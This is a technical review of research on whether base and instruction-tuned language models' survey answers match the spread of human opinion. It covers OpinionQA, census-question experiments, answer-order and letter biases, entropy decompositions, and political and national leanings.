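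Later tuned models can at least describe the spread when asked. When *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* had models state percentages for particular groups on OpinionQA questions, a version of Claude 3.5 scored between 92 and 93 out of 100 for every age group and region, while OLMo 2 7B, a much smaller tuned model, scored between 62 and 69. These scores are for stated percentages, so they are not comparable with the ones above.

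### Signs of trouble in the base models

The base models look fairly good in the paper's main comparison, but three other results suggest that their scores depend less on knowledge of public opinion than one might hope.

Some of the base models' probability went to text that was not an answer. Santurkar and colleagues added up the probability on the real answer options, leaving out refusal, and found an average of at least 30% for every model, which they considered reasonable. The figures were notably higher for the tuned models. For a model near the bottom of that range, up to 70% of the probability is on refusing or on unrelated continuations, which the scores don't show. The scores can still be informative, because a model can put little probability on the answers and still rank them sensibly. But the low totals suggest that these older base models often failed to follow the questionnaire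 format, which would also explain why a dummy example helped davinci so much. Newer base models seem to have less trouble with this, judging by Hu and colleagues' check of the small Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The way the researchers handled missing answer letters may have made AI21's models look slightly better than they should. AI21 revealed only the ten most likely tokens, while OpenAI revealed 100. If an answer letter was missing from the list, the researchers gave it the highest probability it could have had. This can only overstate the probability of unlikely answers, so it makes a distribution look slightly wider than it is.

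Refusals are a bigger problem. The four base models put between 13% and 21% of their option probability on "Refused", while only 1.5% of people refused. The paper's main text describes refusal rates as low for all models, which is true of OpenAI's larger tuned models, at 2% to 4%, but not of the base models. On a question with four real options, a model that spread its probability evenly over the letters would put 20% on "Refused". The base models' rates are about what one would expect if they barely distinguished "Refused" from the other options, so they seem unlikely to reflect caution.

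The representativeness score excludes refusals because they have no natural place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". This is sensible, but it favors the base models. If refusals were included, ada's average total variation distance from the public would be at least 0.155 from refusals alone, compared with 0.005 for text-davinci-003. On this one measure, tuning brought OpenAI's larger models much closer to the public.

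The oddest result is ada's top score. Ada has 350 million parameters, and davinci, which is 500 times larger, scored lower in both runs. AI21's two base models show no clear benefit from size either. The larger one, with ten times as many parameters, scored 0.002 higher in Pew's order and 0.004 lower after shuffling. Larger models generally predict text better, so they should have scored higher if the score reflected what a model had learned about American opinion. The ranking also depended on the prompt. With the dummy example, ada's score rose only from 0.826 to 0.832, and the other three base models overtook it. Most models improved when told which group to answer for, and ada was the main exception.

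Ada may simply have spread its probability over the answer letters, largely regardless of the question. The uniform baseline scored 0.82 on the invented question, about the same as ada's average here, though real questions will differ. Varied answers can evidently score well without any polling data. *PersonalLLM* (2024), a benchmark for adapting chatbots to individual users, simulated a population of users by giving each a different weighted mix of reward models. That population scored 0.839, above all nine models with the bare prompt, although it had not been fitted to the polls.

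Santurkar and colleagues mention a random baseline, but it picks one option per question, which makes it much easier to beat than an even spread. On the invented question, this baseline would average only 0.58. Beating it would show only that a model doesn't put all its probability on a random answer. To credit ada or davinci with any knowledge of public opinion, one would have to show that they do better than an even spread on the same questions, and that their preferences follow the answers when the answer letters change.

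## What changes when the answer options are reordered

A model that has learned an opinion should choose the same answer text when the options are reordered. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on 43 models and found that the base models' answers depended mostly on the options' letters and order. When the researchers averaged over the different orders, the base models gave every option a nearly equal share on every question.

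### The census questions

The 25 questions come from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They ask for facts such as a person's sex, health insurance, military service and income. About 3.2 million people answered, so the share giving each answer is very precise. How evenly people split between the answers varies a lot by question. Each sex makes up close to half the population, while most people answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months.

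Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, including base models such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-3, and tuned ones such as the Llama chat models and GPT-4. They gave each model one question at a time and recorded the probability it gave each answer letter. Then they repeated this with the answers in every possible order, up to a limit of 5,000 orders per question, or 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. The letters always stayed in alphabetical order. A question with four options has 24 possible orders, and one with six has 720.

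Census questions aren't opinion questions, and these ask about "this person" without describing anyone. Still, a model that had learned how Americans usually answer them would put most of its probability on "no" for the birth question. The researchers got very similar results when they repeated the main tests, without OpenAI's models, on the Pew questions in OpinionQA and on two international opinion surveys.

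### Why small base models look narrow

With the options in the Census Bureau's order, the entropy of base models' answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and the larger models often matched the uniform baseline. A model's entropy varied little between questions. It was about the same on the sex question as on the birth question, although the spread of people's answers differs greatly between the two.

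The main cause of this pattern was a preference for the letter A, so the pattern alone doesn't show that small base models are underdispersed or that scale cures it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this "A-bias" as the average probability of A over all orders of the options, minus 1/k for a question with k options. On a yes-or-no question, a model with no preference for either letter scores 0 and a model that always picks A scores 0.5. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and it was about as strong in tuned models as in base models. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to put nearly all their probability on A. Reversing the two answers to the sex question could therefore make GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

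The letter A normally labels the first option, so the researchers ran a second test in which any letter could label any position. Small models still favored the letter A, and this preference was stronger than their preference for the first position. One possible reason is that "A" often begins an English sentence. To check this, the researchers replaced the label B with I, which begins sentences even more often, and the small models switched to favoring I. With labels such as R, S and N, preferences for particular letters became somewhat less common, but preferences for particular positions grew.

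So small base models probably show a narrow spread of opinion because they fail to treat the letters as answer labels. This doesn't count against the theoretical expectation that base models rarely drop a popular answer, because these models were hardly choosing between the answers.

### What an average over orders can show

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate the averaging with the birth question. The model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11 in one order, and 0.80 and 0.15 in the other. When the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%, A gets 88% in the first order and 84% in the second. Since A means "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, averaging the two orders gives a 52/48 split between the answers.

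When the researchers reordered the answer options, normalized entropy was close to 1 for every question and every base model, and it no longer showed a trend with model size.

A flat average can arise in two ways, however. A model that always picks A puts all its probability on one option in each prompt, but its answers are uniform when averaged over the orders. A model that gives every option equal probability on each prompt has the same uniform average. Splitting the entropy of the average into two parts distinguishes these cases. One part is the average entropy on single prompts, and the other is the mutual information between order and answer, which is how much knowing the order reduces the uncertainty about the answer. The table shows this split for a yes-or-no question. All rows except the third are invented.

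| Answerer | "Yes" when labeled A (%) | "Yes" when labeled B (%) | Average entropy on one prompt | Entropy of the average | Part due to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Indifferent | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The birth example | 88 | 16 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Leans toward "yes", ignores letters | 90 | 90 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Always answers "yes" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

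The fixed-order results mostly explain why the base models' answers look flat when averaged over option orders. Small base models had low entropy on a single prompt, so their averages are flat because they favor particular letters regardless of which answers those letters label. The larger base models were already close to uniform on a single prompt, so they were nearly indifferent between the answers, and "overdispersed" describes them correctly with or without averaging.

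Averaging the probabilities from both orders can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model would split 90/10 in favor of "yes" if the letters had no effect, but its bias toward A multiplies the odds of whichever answer is labeled A by 99. It then gives "yes" 99.9% when "yes" is A and 8% when it is B, for an average of 54/46. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would recover the 90/10 split. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a related correction, which estimates a model's preference among labels from a prompt with no content and removes it. In the birth example, averaging the log odds only changes 52/48 to 54/46, so averaging the probabilities hid little there. But for the smallest models, which put almost all their probability on A, an average near 50/50 is weak evidence that they had learned nothing about the answers.

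### Closer to uniform than to the census

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the option orders, then calculated their mean KL divergence from the census answers and from the uniform baseline across the 25 questions. Every model's answers were closer to uniform than to those of the US population or any state.

For base models this follows from their flat answers. The entropy of the tuned models' answers varied much more between questions but was still generally higher than that of the census answers. Tuning clearly reduced divergence from the census only in the larger models, from about 70 billion parameters upward. GPT-4's answers were the closest to the census, but they were closer to it than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

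A model can be closer to uniform than to the census and still predict the census better than a uniform guess would. Suppose 95% of people answer no and a model gives "no" a probability of 75%. The model's divergence is 0.13 from uniform and 0.23 from the human answers, but a 50/50 guess has a divergence of 0.83 from the human answers, so the model has removed almost three quarters of the guess's error. GPT-4 may therefore have predicted the census better than a uniform guess on many of the other 19 questions. This direction of the divergence also penalizes spread-out answers heavily, because they give probability to options that few people choose. A model that always answered no would have a divergence of only 0.05 from the human answers.

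Averaged over the option orders, the base models' answers were practically the same as the uniform guess. On the OpinionQA questions, too, all the tested models were closer to the uniform baseline than to any of the 60 demographic groups. This confirms the suspicion about ada's high score, at least for similar base models. The even spread also makes a model seem to resemble groups whose own answers are more even.

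Because a better prompt might have drawn out more knowledge, the researchers tried eight other versions on the openly available models, including the dummy example from OpinionQA, an interview format and an instruction to answer as a member of a US household. The main findings held. If the base models' answers were flat because the models were averaging over too many possible respondents, one sentence naming the country was not enough to fix it.

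In a separate test, the models filled in whole census questionnaires, with each answer drawn at random from the model's probabilities and added to the prompt for the next question. A classifier trained to tell these forms from real ones was right more than 90% of the time for every model, with or without shuffled options. This test is harder than matching the share of each answer on individual questions, because the answers on a form also have to be consistent with each other, for instance in how age relates to income.

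### How tuned models can be both too narrow and too wide

Santurkar and colleagues found the spread of text-davinci-003's answers far too narrow, while the census study found the spread of tuned models' answers too wide. Much of this conflict arises because the first result is for single prompts and the second is for averages over many orders of the answer options. If a tuned model is nearly certain on every prompt but its answer changes with the order, its spread is too narrow on each prompt and can be too wide in the average.

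Human answers are also less spread out on the census questions than in OpinionQA. Their average normalized entropy is about 0.5 to 0.6 for the states in the census data and roughly 0.7 to 0.85 for the groups in OpinionQA. The same model's answers could therefore easily be more spread out than people's on the census and less spread out on opinion polls.

Some tuned models would still give a narrow range of answers after averaging over option orders. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave a tuned model 20 OpinionQA questions, each with five descriptions of a respondent, and asked every combination 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations the answer never changed, and the average entropy was 9% of its maximum. Some narrowness is reasonable here, since each prompt described one person. It is less reasonable in another test, where the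 prompt told the model to spread its answers evenly over five options and it gave the same one 94% of the time. When the target was a 30/70 split between A and B, the model also gave a single answer. Swapping the two options moved that answer to the other letter, so the model was following the option's content, and averaging over both orders would not have widened its answers.

### When the first letter differs from the written answer

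Letter probabilities are open to further doubt in tuned models, because a chat model may not begin its reply with a letter. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about fear of terrorist attacks. C had the highest first-token probability among the answer letters, but the model wrote "Sure!" and then chose A.

One study compared the option letter each model ranked highest with the answer it wrote, using six chat models, 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues and ten random orders of the options. A classifier that was 99% accurate on test examples matched the written replies to options. Under the loosest instruction, the two methods disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B Chat and 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals caused a large part of the disagreement, and the 7B model refused up to about half the questions, but many mismatches remained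 when refusals were excluded. Telling the models to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

The dummy example made things worse for most models. Its sample answer is C. With this example in the prompt, Llama 2 70B Chat ranked C first about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked for a reply starting with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. An example with no opinion in it can still introduce a letter bias.

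Written answers also changed less when the options were reordered. For Llama 2 7B Chat, entropy across the ten orders was 1.19 for the top-ranked letter and 0.41 for the written answer, and five of the six models showed the same pattern. Refusals probably explain some of this, since a model that refuses in every order is perfectly consistent. Even so, Wang and colleagues give a good reason to distrust part of the census result for tuned models. The census result relies on first-token probabilities and includes the same Llama 2 chat models, whose written answers might have been narrower.

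Base models have no separate chat reply to check against, and the answers they write out when asked can be invalid. *Social Bias or Social Desirability? (2026)* gave people and models the same short scenarios to rate. Base models produced far more invalid answers than tuned ones and often listed several options instead of choosing one.

### Whether the biases resemble people's

People, like models, are sensitive to the order of options, but the evidence mostly suggests that models have not picked up people's habits from human text. Tjuatja and others tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions, with changes in wording and order known to sway people. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the models generally did not shift as people do. RLHF made them less sensitive to the changes that bias people but more sensitive to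 changes that don't, such as typing errors.

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine tuned models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each question 25 times with the answer options in the normal order and 25 times with them reversed. All nine models chose the same answer more often when it came last than when it came first, from 5% more often to about 20 times as often. People tend to favor early options when they read a survey and late ones when they hear it, so these models lean the opposite way from human readers.

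The direction of the bias varies across models and formats, since the small base models in the census test favored A and, less strongly, the first position. It also varies on yes-or-no questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that some current tuned and reasoning models lean heavily toward "yes" and others toward "no", regardless of the question, whereas people tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests.

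Reordering the options can change answers enough to obscure a difference of opinion. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average response of a small tuned model, Phi-3-mini, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. To account for this, the researchers reversed the scale for half of the samples, a simple form of order-averaging.

### Repeats on newer base models

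In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) repeated the reordering test on more than thirty models, many of them base and tuned pairs from 2024. They used ten questions from the European Values Study with five-point answer scales. Each question had 5,760 versions, covering all 120 answer orders, eight languages, letter or number labels, and three prompt endings. They recorded only the model's top-ranked option for each version, then calculated the entropy of these choices across all versions. The maximum is 2.32 bits, which occurs when a model chooses all five answers equally often.

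| Model | Entropy of choices, base (bits) | Entropy of choices, tuned (bits) | Due to order, base (bits) | Due to order, tuned (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.28 | 1.50 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.07 | 1.59 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.32 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Nemo | 2.21 | 1.93 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.18 | 1.84 | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The base models again chose each answer about equally often, with Qwen2.5 a partial exception. For the Llama 70B base model, knowing the order of the options removed 41% of the uncertainty about its choice, compared with 14% for the tuned version. Tuning therefore made the choice depend much more on what the options meant, although Gemma's tuned version remained almost as inconsistent as its base model.

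The figure for order alone probably understates how much the base models were choosing by position. A model that always took the first option when the labels were letters and the last when they were numbers would be ignoring the content entirely, yet order would account for only 1.32 of its 2.32 bits. Gemma's 1.20 is not far below that. However, recording only the top option discards how spread out each answer was, so a model that slightly prefers the first position looks the same as one that is certain of it. The results therefore show that base models' favorites follow the format, but not how strong those preferences are.

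Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, tested eight openly available models, in base and tuned versions, on 1,235 OpinionQA questions. Each question had five rewordings of its answer scale and six orders of its options. The base models favored early options, were sensitive to the choice of labels and sometimes reversed their position on the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance in responses between equivalent versions of a question by about half. This drop is a gain in reliability, but it does not directly measure how widely a model's answers spread on any one version. For tuned models with shuffled options, removing the labels improved consistency further.

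Two studies found base models more stable than tuned ones. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) put example survey answers in the prompt, and the measured political bias then varied less in base models than in tuned ones. Randomly chosen example answers also reduced the variation considerably, which suggests that much of base models' instability comes from not recognizing the format. But the random answers often led to a different measured bias than the real ones did, and for Llama 3.1 70B's base model, the bias on environmental questions changed sign. The examples evidently made the answers more consistent without revealing a fixed opinion.

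The other study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), found that base models were more consistent than tuned ones, and about equally consistent on every topic. One would expect both findings from a model that spreads its answers almost evenly whatever the question, because two nearly uniform distributions are always close to each other.

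## Which groups base and tuned models resemble

A base model whose answers barely depend on the question can still seem to represent some groups better than others. In OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues found that the base models were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, educated and richer people. The base models' pattern probably reflects how evenly each group's responses are spread across the answer options more than whose opinions the models learned. The tuned models' political shift is harder to explain this way.

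### The group scores in OpinionQA

A group score uses the same formula as the representativeness score, but compares the model with one group's answers instead of everyone's. The scores below are for two base models and two tuned ones, with the answer options in Pew's order.

| Group | j1-grande (base) | davinci (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
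| Income under $30,000 | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.813 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.794 | 0.777 | 0.790 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.827 | 0.801 | 0.812 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.788 | 0.775 | 0.789 | 0.716 |
| Very conservative | 0.805 | 0.772 | 0.778 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.810 | 0.792 | 0.804 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.788 | 0.721 |
| Protestant | 0.811 | 0.787 | 0.797 | 0.694 |
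| Atheist | 0.772 | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.713 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.815 | 0.795 | 0.808 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.791 | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.698 |
| Never married | 0.815 | 0.795 | 0.808 | 0.699 |
| Widowed | 0.799 | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.694 |

In all four base models, the score falls as income and education rise. In text-davinci-003 the score rises with both, and the best-fitting ideological group changes from moderates to liberals. AI21's tuned model, j1-grande-v2-beta, and OpenAI's small text-ada-001 keep the base pattern, while text-davinci-001 hardly distinguishes between income or education groups. The move towards richer and better-educated people is clear only in text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

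Most of these gaps are small, and none of the models resembles any group closely. The gap between j1-grande's scores for the poorest and richest groups is 0.031, equivalent to 3 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Its score for the poorest group is 0.175 short of a perfect match, more than five times that gap. Text-davinci-003 has a wider gap of 0.060 between liberals and very conservative people, but its score for liberals is still 0.279 short of a perfect match.

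Santurkar and colleagues list people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers among the groups that fit poorly in every model. People over 65 have the lowest score of the four age groups in seven of the nine models, and widowed people fit poorly in most. The evidence is weaker for churchgoers, because in all four base models people who never attend services score slightly lower than those who attend more than once a week. People who described their religion as "nothing in particular" score about as high as Protestants and Catholics, so the match with those two groups isn't specifically religious.

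The researchers suggest that base models resemble each other because they learned from similar pools of internet writers. They suggest that OpenAI's tuned models may reflect the crowdworkers described in the company's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model. Those workers were mostly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. Their demographics fit the shift reasonably well, but OpenAI did not publish the data behind its commercial models, so the link is a guess.

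Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether a model resembles the same groups on every subject. They divided the questions into 23 topics and found the group closest to the model on each, separately for traits such as income, religion and ideology. Their consistency score is the share of topics on which the closest group matches the model's closest group overall, averaged over the traits. The base models score between 0.56 and 0.62, so a different group is closest on about four topics in ten. Text-davinci-003 and AI21's tuned model both score 0.575, and the other three tuned models score between 0.39 and 0.50. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 lean liberal overall but are closest to conservatives on religion.

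### Closeness to the most evenly divided group

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the base models' pattern. If a model gives every option nearly the same probability, it will be closest to the group whose answers are most evenly divided, whatever that group thinks.

Suppose two groups rank four ordered options the same way, but one splits 40/35/15/10 and the other, more united, splits 60/25/10/5. The table shows each group's scores against the uniform baseline and the two invented models from the first section.

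| Answerer | Shares (%) | Score against the divided group | Score against the united group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | 25/25/25/25 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Base-like model | 30/27/23/20 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Tuned-like model | 97/2/1/0 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Both groups and both models put the options in the same order. Tuning changed only how spread out the model's answers were, so someone who saw just the scores might wrongly conclude that it had moved the model from the first group's opinions to the second's.

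In the census data, each model was closer to the US states whose residents' answers had higher entropy, both with the options in their original order and after averaging over many orders. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the OpinionQA polls and on about 2,300 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys and the World Values Survey, with 60 national populations. Models were again closer to groups whose answers had higher entropy, most clearly after averaging over option orders.

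The same reanalysis explains most of the best and worst matches that Santurkar and colleagues named. In the Pew polls, low-income people have the most even answers of the income groups, moderates the most even of the ideological groups, and Protestants and Catholics the most even of the religious groups. People over 65 have the least even answers of the age groups, and widowed people the least even of the marital-status groups. A base model would therefore produce much the same list of matches even if it had learned no group's opinions. It could also score fairly well on topic consistency if the same groups had the most even answers on most topics.

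When the Pew poll options stayed in their original order, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models were exceptions to the usual trend. The closeness of these three tuned models to a group didn't correlate with how evenly the group answered. They had used the most pretraining compute of the models in the reanalysis. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the trend held for all the models after averaging over option orders. The exceptions may have been a product of option order. Alternatively, these models may have learned some real information about groups, which averaging obscured along with the order bias.

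The researchers suggest that the shift in OpenAI's models towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could also be an artifact. But they left those models out of the Pew reanalysis because of the cost, so they never tested this explanation on them.

### What evenness can't explain

OpinionQA's shuffled run allows a rough test. In the invented example, narrowing the answers moved the gap from 0.11 in favor of the divided group to 0.11 in favor of the united one. When two groups lean the same way, narrowing can reverse the gap but shouldn't make it much larger. A much larger gap suggests that the groups favor different answers and the model's answers match one side. In the table below, a positive gap means the first group fits better.

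| Groups compared | davinci, scores | davinci, gap | text-davinci-003, scores | text-davinci-003, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 / $100,000 or more | 0.811 / 0.790 | 0.021 | 0.674 / 0.692 | −0.018 |
| Less than high school / postgraduate | 0.810 / 0.784 | 0.026 | 0.664 / 0.703 | −0.039 |
| Aged 18 to 29 / 65 or over | 0.810 / 0.779 | 0.031 | 0.690 / 0.673 | 0.017 |
| Very conservative / liberal | 0.792 / 0.782 | 0.010 | 0.639 / 0.708 | −0.069 |
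| Republican / Democrat | 0.787 / 0.784 | 0.003 | 0.656 / 0.703 | −0.047 |

The income gap reverses at about its original size, so narrower answers could explain all of it, and a good part of the education gap too. The age gap is different because narrowing should have favored people over 65, whose answers are the least evenly spread, but text-davinci-003 still matches them worst. This suggests that the model favors answers that older people choose less often, which is at least consistent with there being almost no older crowdworkers.

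The political gaps are probably too large to be caused by evenness. Davinci is about equally close to both parties, while text-davinci-003 is closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.047. Text-davinci-003's base model, code-davinci-002, may already have leaned the same way. Either way, text-davinci-003's answers probably match liberal opinion in direction as well as in spread.

Some party gaps reverse when the answer options are shuffled. In Pew's order, davinci was closer to Democrats by 0.012, but after shuffling it was closer to Republicans by 0.003, so a single run is very weak evidence of a base model's party leaning. AI21's tuned model shifted more, from 0.019 closer to Democrats to 0.011 closer to Republicans. Text-davinci-003 was closer to Democrats both times, by 0.039 and then 0.047. The two earlier text-davinci models were also closer to Democrats in both orders, including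 text-davinci-001, which had only supervised fine-tuning.

### Political tests of newer models

Later researchers have often been unable to get usable answers from base models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, have different majority answers. They gave these questions to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B and recorded the option number with the highest probability. Each model chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time in every set of questions, so the researchers decided that the outputs couldn't count as preferences and left them unscored.

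Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political quizzes, ten times each, to 24 chat models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The chat models mostly scored left of center. On the Political Compass Test, where 0 is the center and −10 the far end, they averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one. The base models scored close to the center, about where random answers would have put them.

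That result is weak evidence of neutrality. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11% for the chat models, even though the prompts ended with a phrase meant to draw out a choice. Without that phrase, and with different sampling settings, the base models' share rose to 60%. Another language model matched each reply to one of the quiz's options. In a sample, its matches agreed with Rozado's own 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% for base models.

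A score near the center can also come either from moderate views on most questions or from left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. Rozado thinks the base models' answers cancelled out, and calls the base results inconclusive. Pretraining could therefore still have produced a political leaning that appears only once tuning has taught the model to answer questions.

Longer texts give base models more chance to show a leaning, because they don't have to choose an option. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, had models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then measured them in three ways:

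- whether their two-word phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in the US Congress
- whether the policy recommendations were left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning
- how positively they wrote about left-leaning and right-leaning politicians, judges and journalists, 290 people in all

On all three measures, base models leaned left, as chat models did, but less strongly. On three political quizzes, they again scored near the center. When Rozado combined the results of the four methods, every base model was less biased than the least biased chat model.

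If this mild leaning is real, some of the chat models' leaning was there before tuning. Its size is uncertain because, as Rozado points out, incoherent text pulls any such measure towards zero. Its direction is also a little uncertain, partly because GPT-4o mini, itself a chat model, did the rating for the second and third measures. On the first measure, Rozado notes that phrases typical of Democrats, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones, such as "balanced budget".

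The format also matters for tuned models. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports a chat model that wrote politically balanced text, and argues that the left lean in earlier studies may come from forcing models to choose between fixed answers. A model forced to choose might default to answers that happen to match liberal positions. OpinionQA also forces a choice, which is a reason to be careful with its results. This explanation fits less well with Rozado's later results, where chat models also leaned left in open-ended writing.

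### Resemblance to countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models with national populations at several stages of training. They tested nine 7-billion-parameter models built on Llama 2 or Mistral, using 245 questions pollsters had asked in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They measured closeness as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The table shows how much closer Llama 2 was to Americans than to three other populations, before and after tuning.

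| Comparison country | Llama 2 base (points) | Llama 2 Chat (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

In every model family the researchers tested, the base model's opinions were closer to those of Nigerians than to those of Americans, and tuning reversed this. Tuning didn't significantly change how much closer the models were to Americans than to Germans or Australians.

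The evenness explanation seems more plausible, since models trained largely on English web text are unlikely to have learned Nigerian opinion better than American opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same trend across national populations, so the models would appear closer to Nigerians than to Americans if Nigerians were more evenly divided on these questions. Some of the later move towards the United States could then come from narrower answers, although a real shift in opinion would look the same on this measure. Distinguishing the two would require the entropy of each country's answers and a run with the options reordered.

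Newer comparisons with countries mostly cover tuned models, and they raise similar doubts. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was about equally close to all six of its best-matching countries. The paper interprets this as the model reflecting an average of countries rather than any one. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used the European Social Survey and found that models fit Scandinavian and central European countries best and some Balkan and Baltic ones worst. The fit differed by 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria, more than between groups within any single demographic trait. As a check, the researchers scored an imaginary respondent who always picks the middle of the scale. They warn that part of the pattern may reflect how extreme each group's answers are, especially for Claude Opus 4.7 and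 a Mistral model, which also tend to choose the middle.

### Where a tuned model's leaning could come from

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified documents in several public training sets and found, on average, about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was roughly 2.5 to 1 in the Pile and 2.3 to 1 in RefinedWeb, both pretraining sets. The post-training sets contained less political material, but it leaned further left, at about 6 to 1 in a supervised fine-tuning set and 4.5 to 1 in a preference-tuning set.

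These ratios fit poorly with the idea that base models' group scores come from the people who wrote the training text. A model that reflected its writers' politics should be closer to Democrats, but after shuffling, all four OpinionQA base models were slightly closer to Republicans. The models' training data may have differed from the sets counted here. Still, Rozado's measures of free text seem better suited than the letter probabilities to detecting an inherited leaning.

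Post-training can turn a modest imbalance in its data into a larger one in the model. Liu and colleagues trained their three base models on answers mixed from two groups in known proportions. On questions the training data covered, the models favored the more common group by more than its share of the data. On other questions, they shifted the same way, but less. The researchers chose questions on which the groups disagreed, so ordinary assistant data would probably have a weaker effect.

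A leaning could also pass from one model to another. Rozado (2024) suggested that many chat models might lean left because their developers trained them on text written by ChatGPT, though he doubted that this explained every case. Liu and colleagues later showed that this can happen. They gave teacher models opposite group preferences, had them answer ordinary test questions in subjects such as mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models took on part of their teacher's preference in every combination tested, although their training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

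Other preferences seem to stay much as they were after pretraining. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit asking which country is best or worst at something, and ranked the world's countries by how likely each model found them as answers. This method compares whole sentences, so a preference for the letter A can't affect it. The rankings were very similar among models built on Llama 2, and also among those built on Mistral, whether or not the models had been tuned.

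Starling, one of the Mistral models, was tuned with a reward model whose country rankings closely matched American public opinion (a correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup poll). But Starling's rankings correlated poorly with the reward model's and stayed close to those of the Mistral base model. The researchers' explanation is that preference tuning doesn't change opinions on subjects missing from its prompts. If they are right, a tuned model's opinions can come from different stages of training depending on the subject.

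## Whether base models' spread follows human disagreement

A base model could spread its answers too evenly on average and still spread them more evenly on questions where people disagree than on questions where they agree. That would suggest the model had learned something about human disagreement but its answers reflected it too weakly. The first studies of base and tuned pairs can't show this pattern, because they reported averages over whole surveys. The largest later study sorted its questions by how much people disagree, but it measured base and tuned models differently.

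### Average spread in the first pairs

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues tested their argument about cross-entropy training on two sets of questions. The first was 741 questions that people in both the United States and Japan had answered, taken from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international polls. The second was the Machine Personality Inventory, in which respondents rate how accurately each of 120 items, such as "Make friends easily", describes them.

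To get the base models to reply with a letter, the researchers started each prompt with three example questions and randomly chosen answers. They averaged each model's letter probabilities over five prompts with different example answers, so that no single set of examples could sway the results. As with averaging over option orders, the averaged probabilities can be more even than those from any one prompt, so some of the spread reported below may come from the averaging.

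The table shows the results on the poll questions. The entropies are not normalized. If the researchers used natural logarithms, an even split over four options would have an entropy of 1.39. The distances are Jensen-Shannon distances from Americans' answers. The last column is for a control test, described next.

| Model | Training | Entropy | Distance from Americans | Distance after shuffling |
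|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Base | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Alpaca (from LLaMA) | SFT | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
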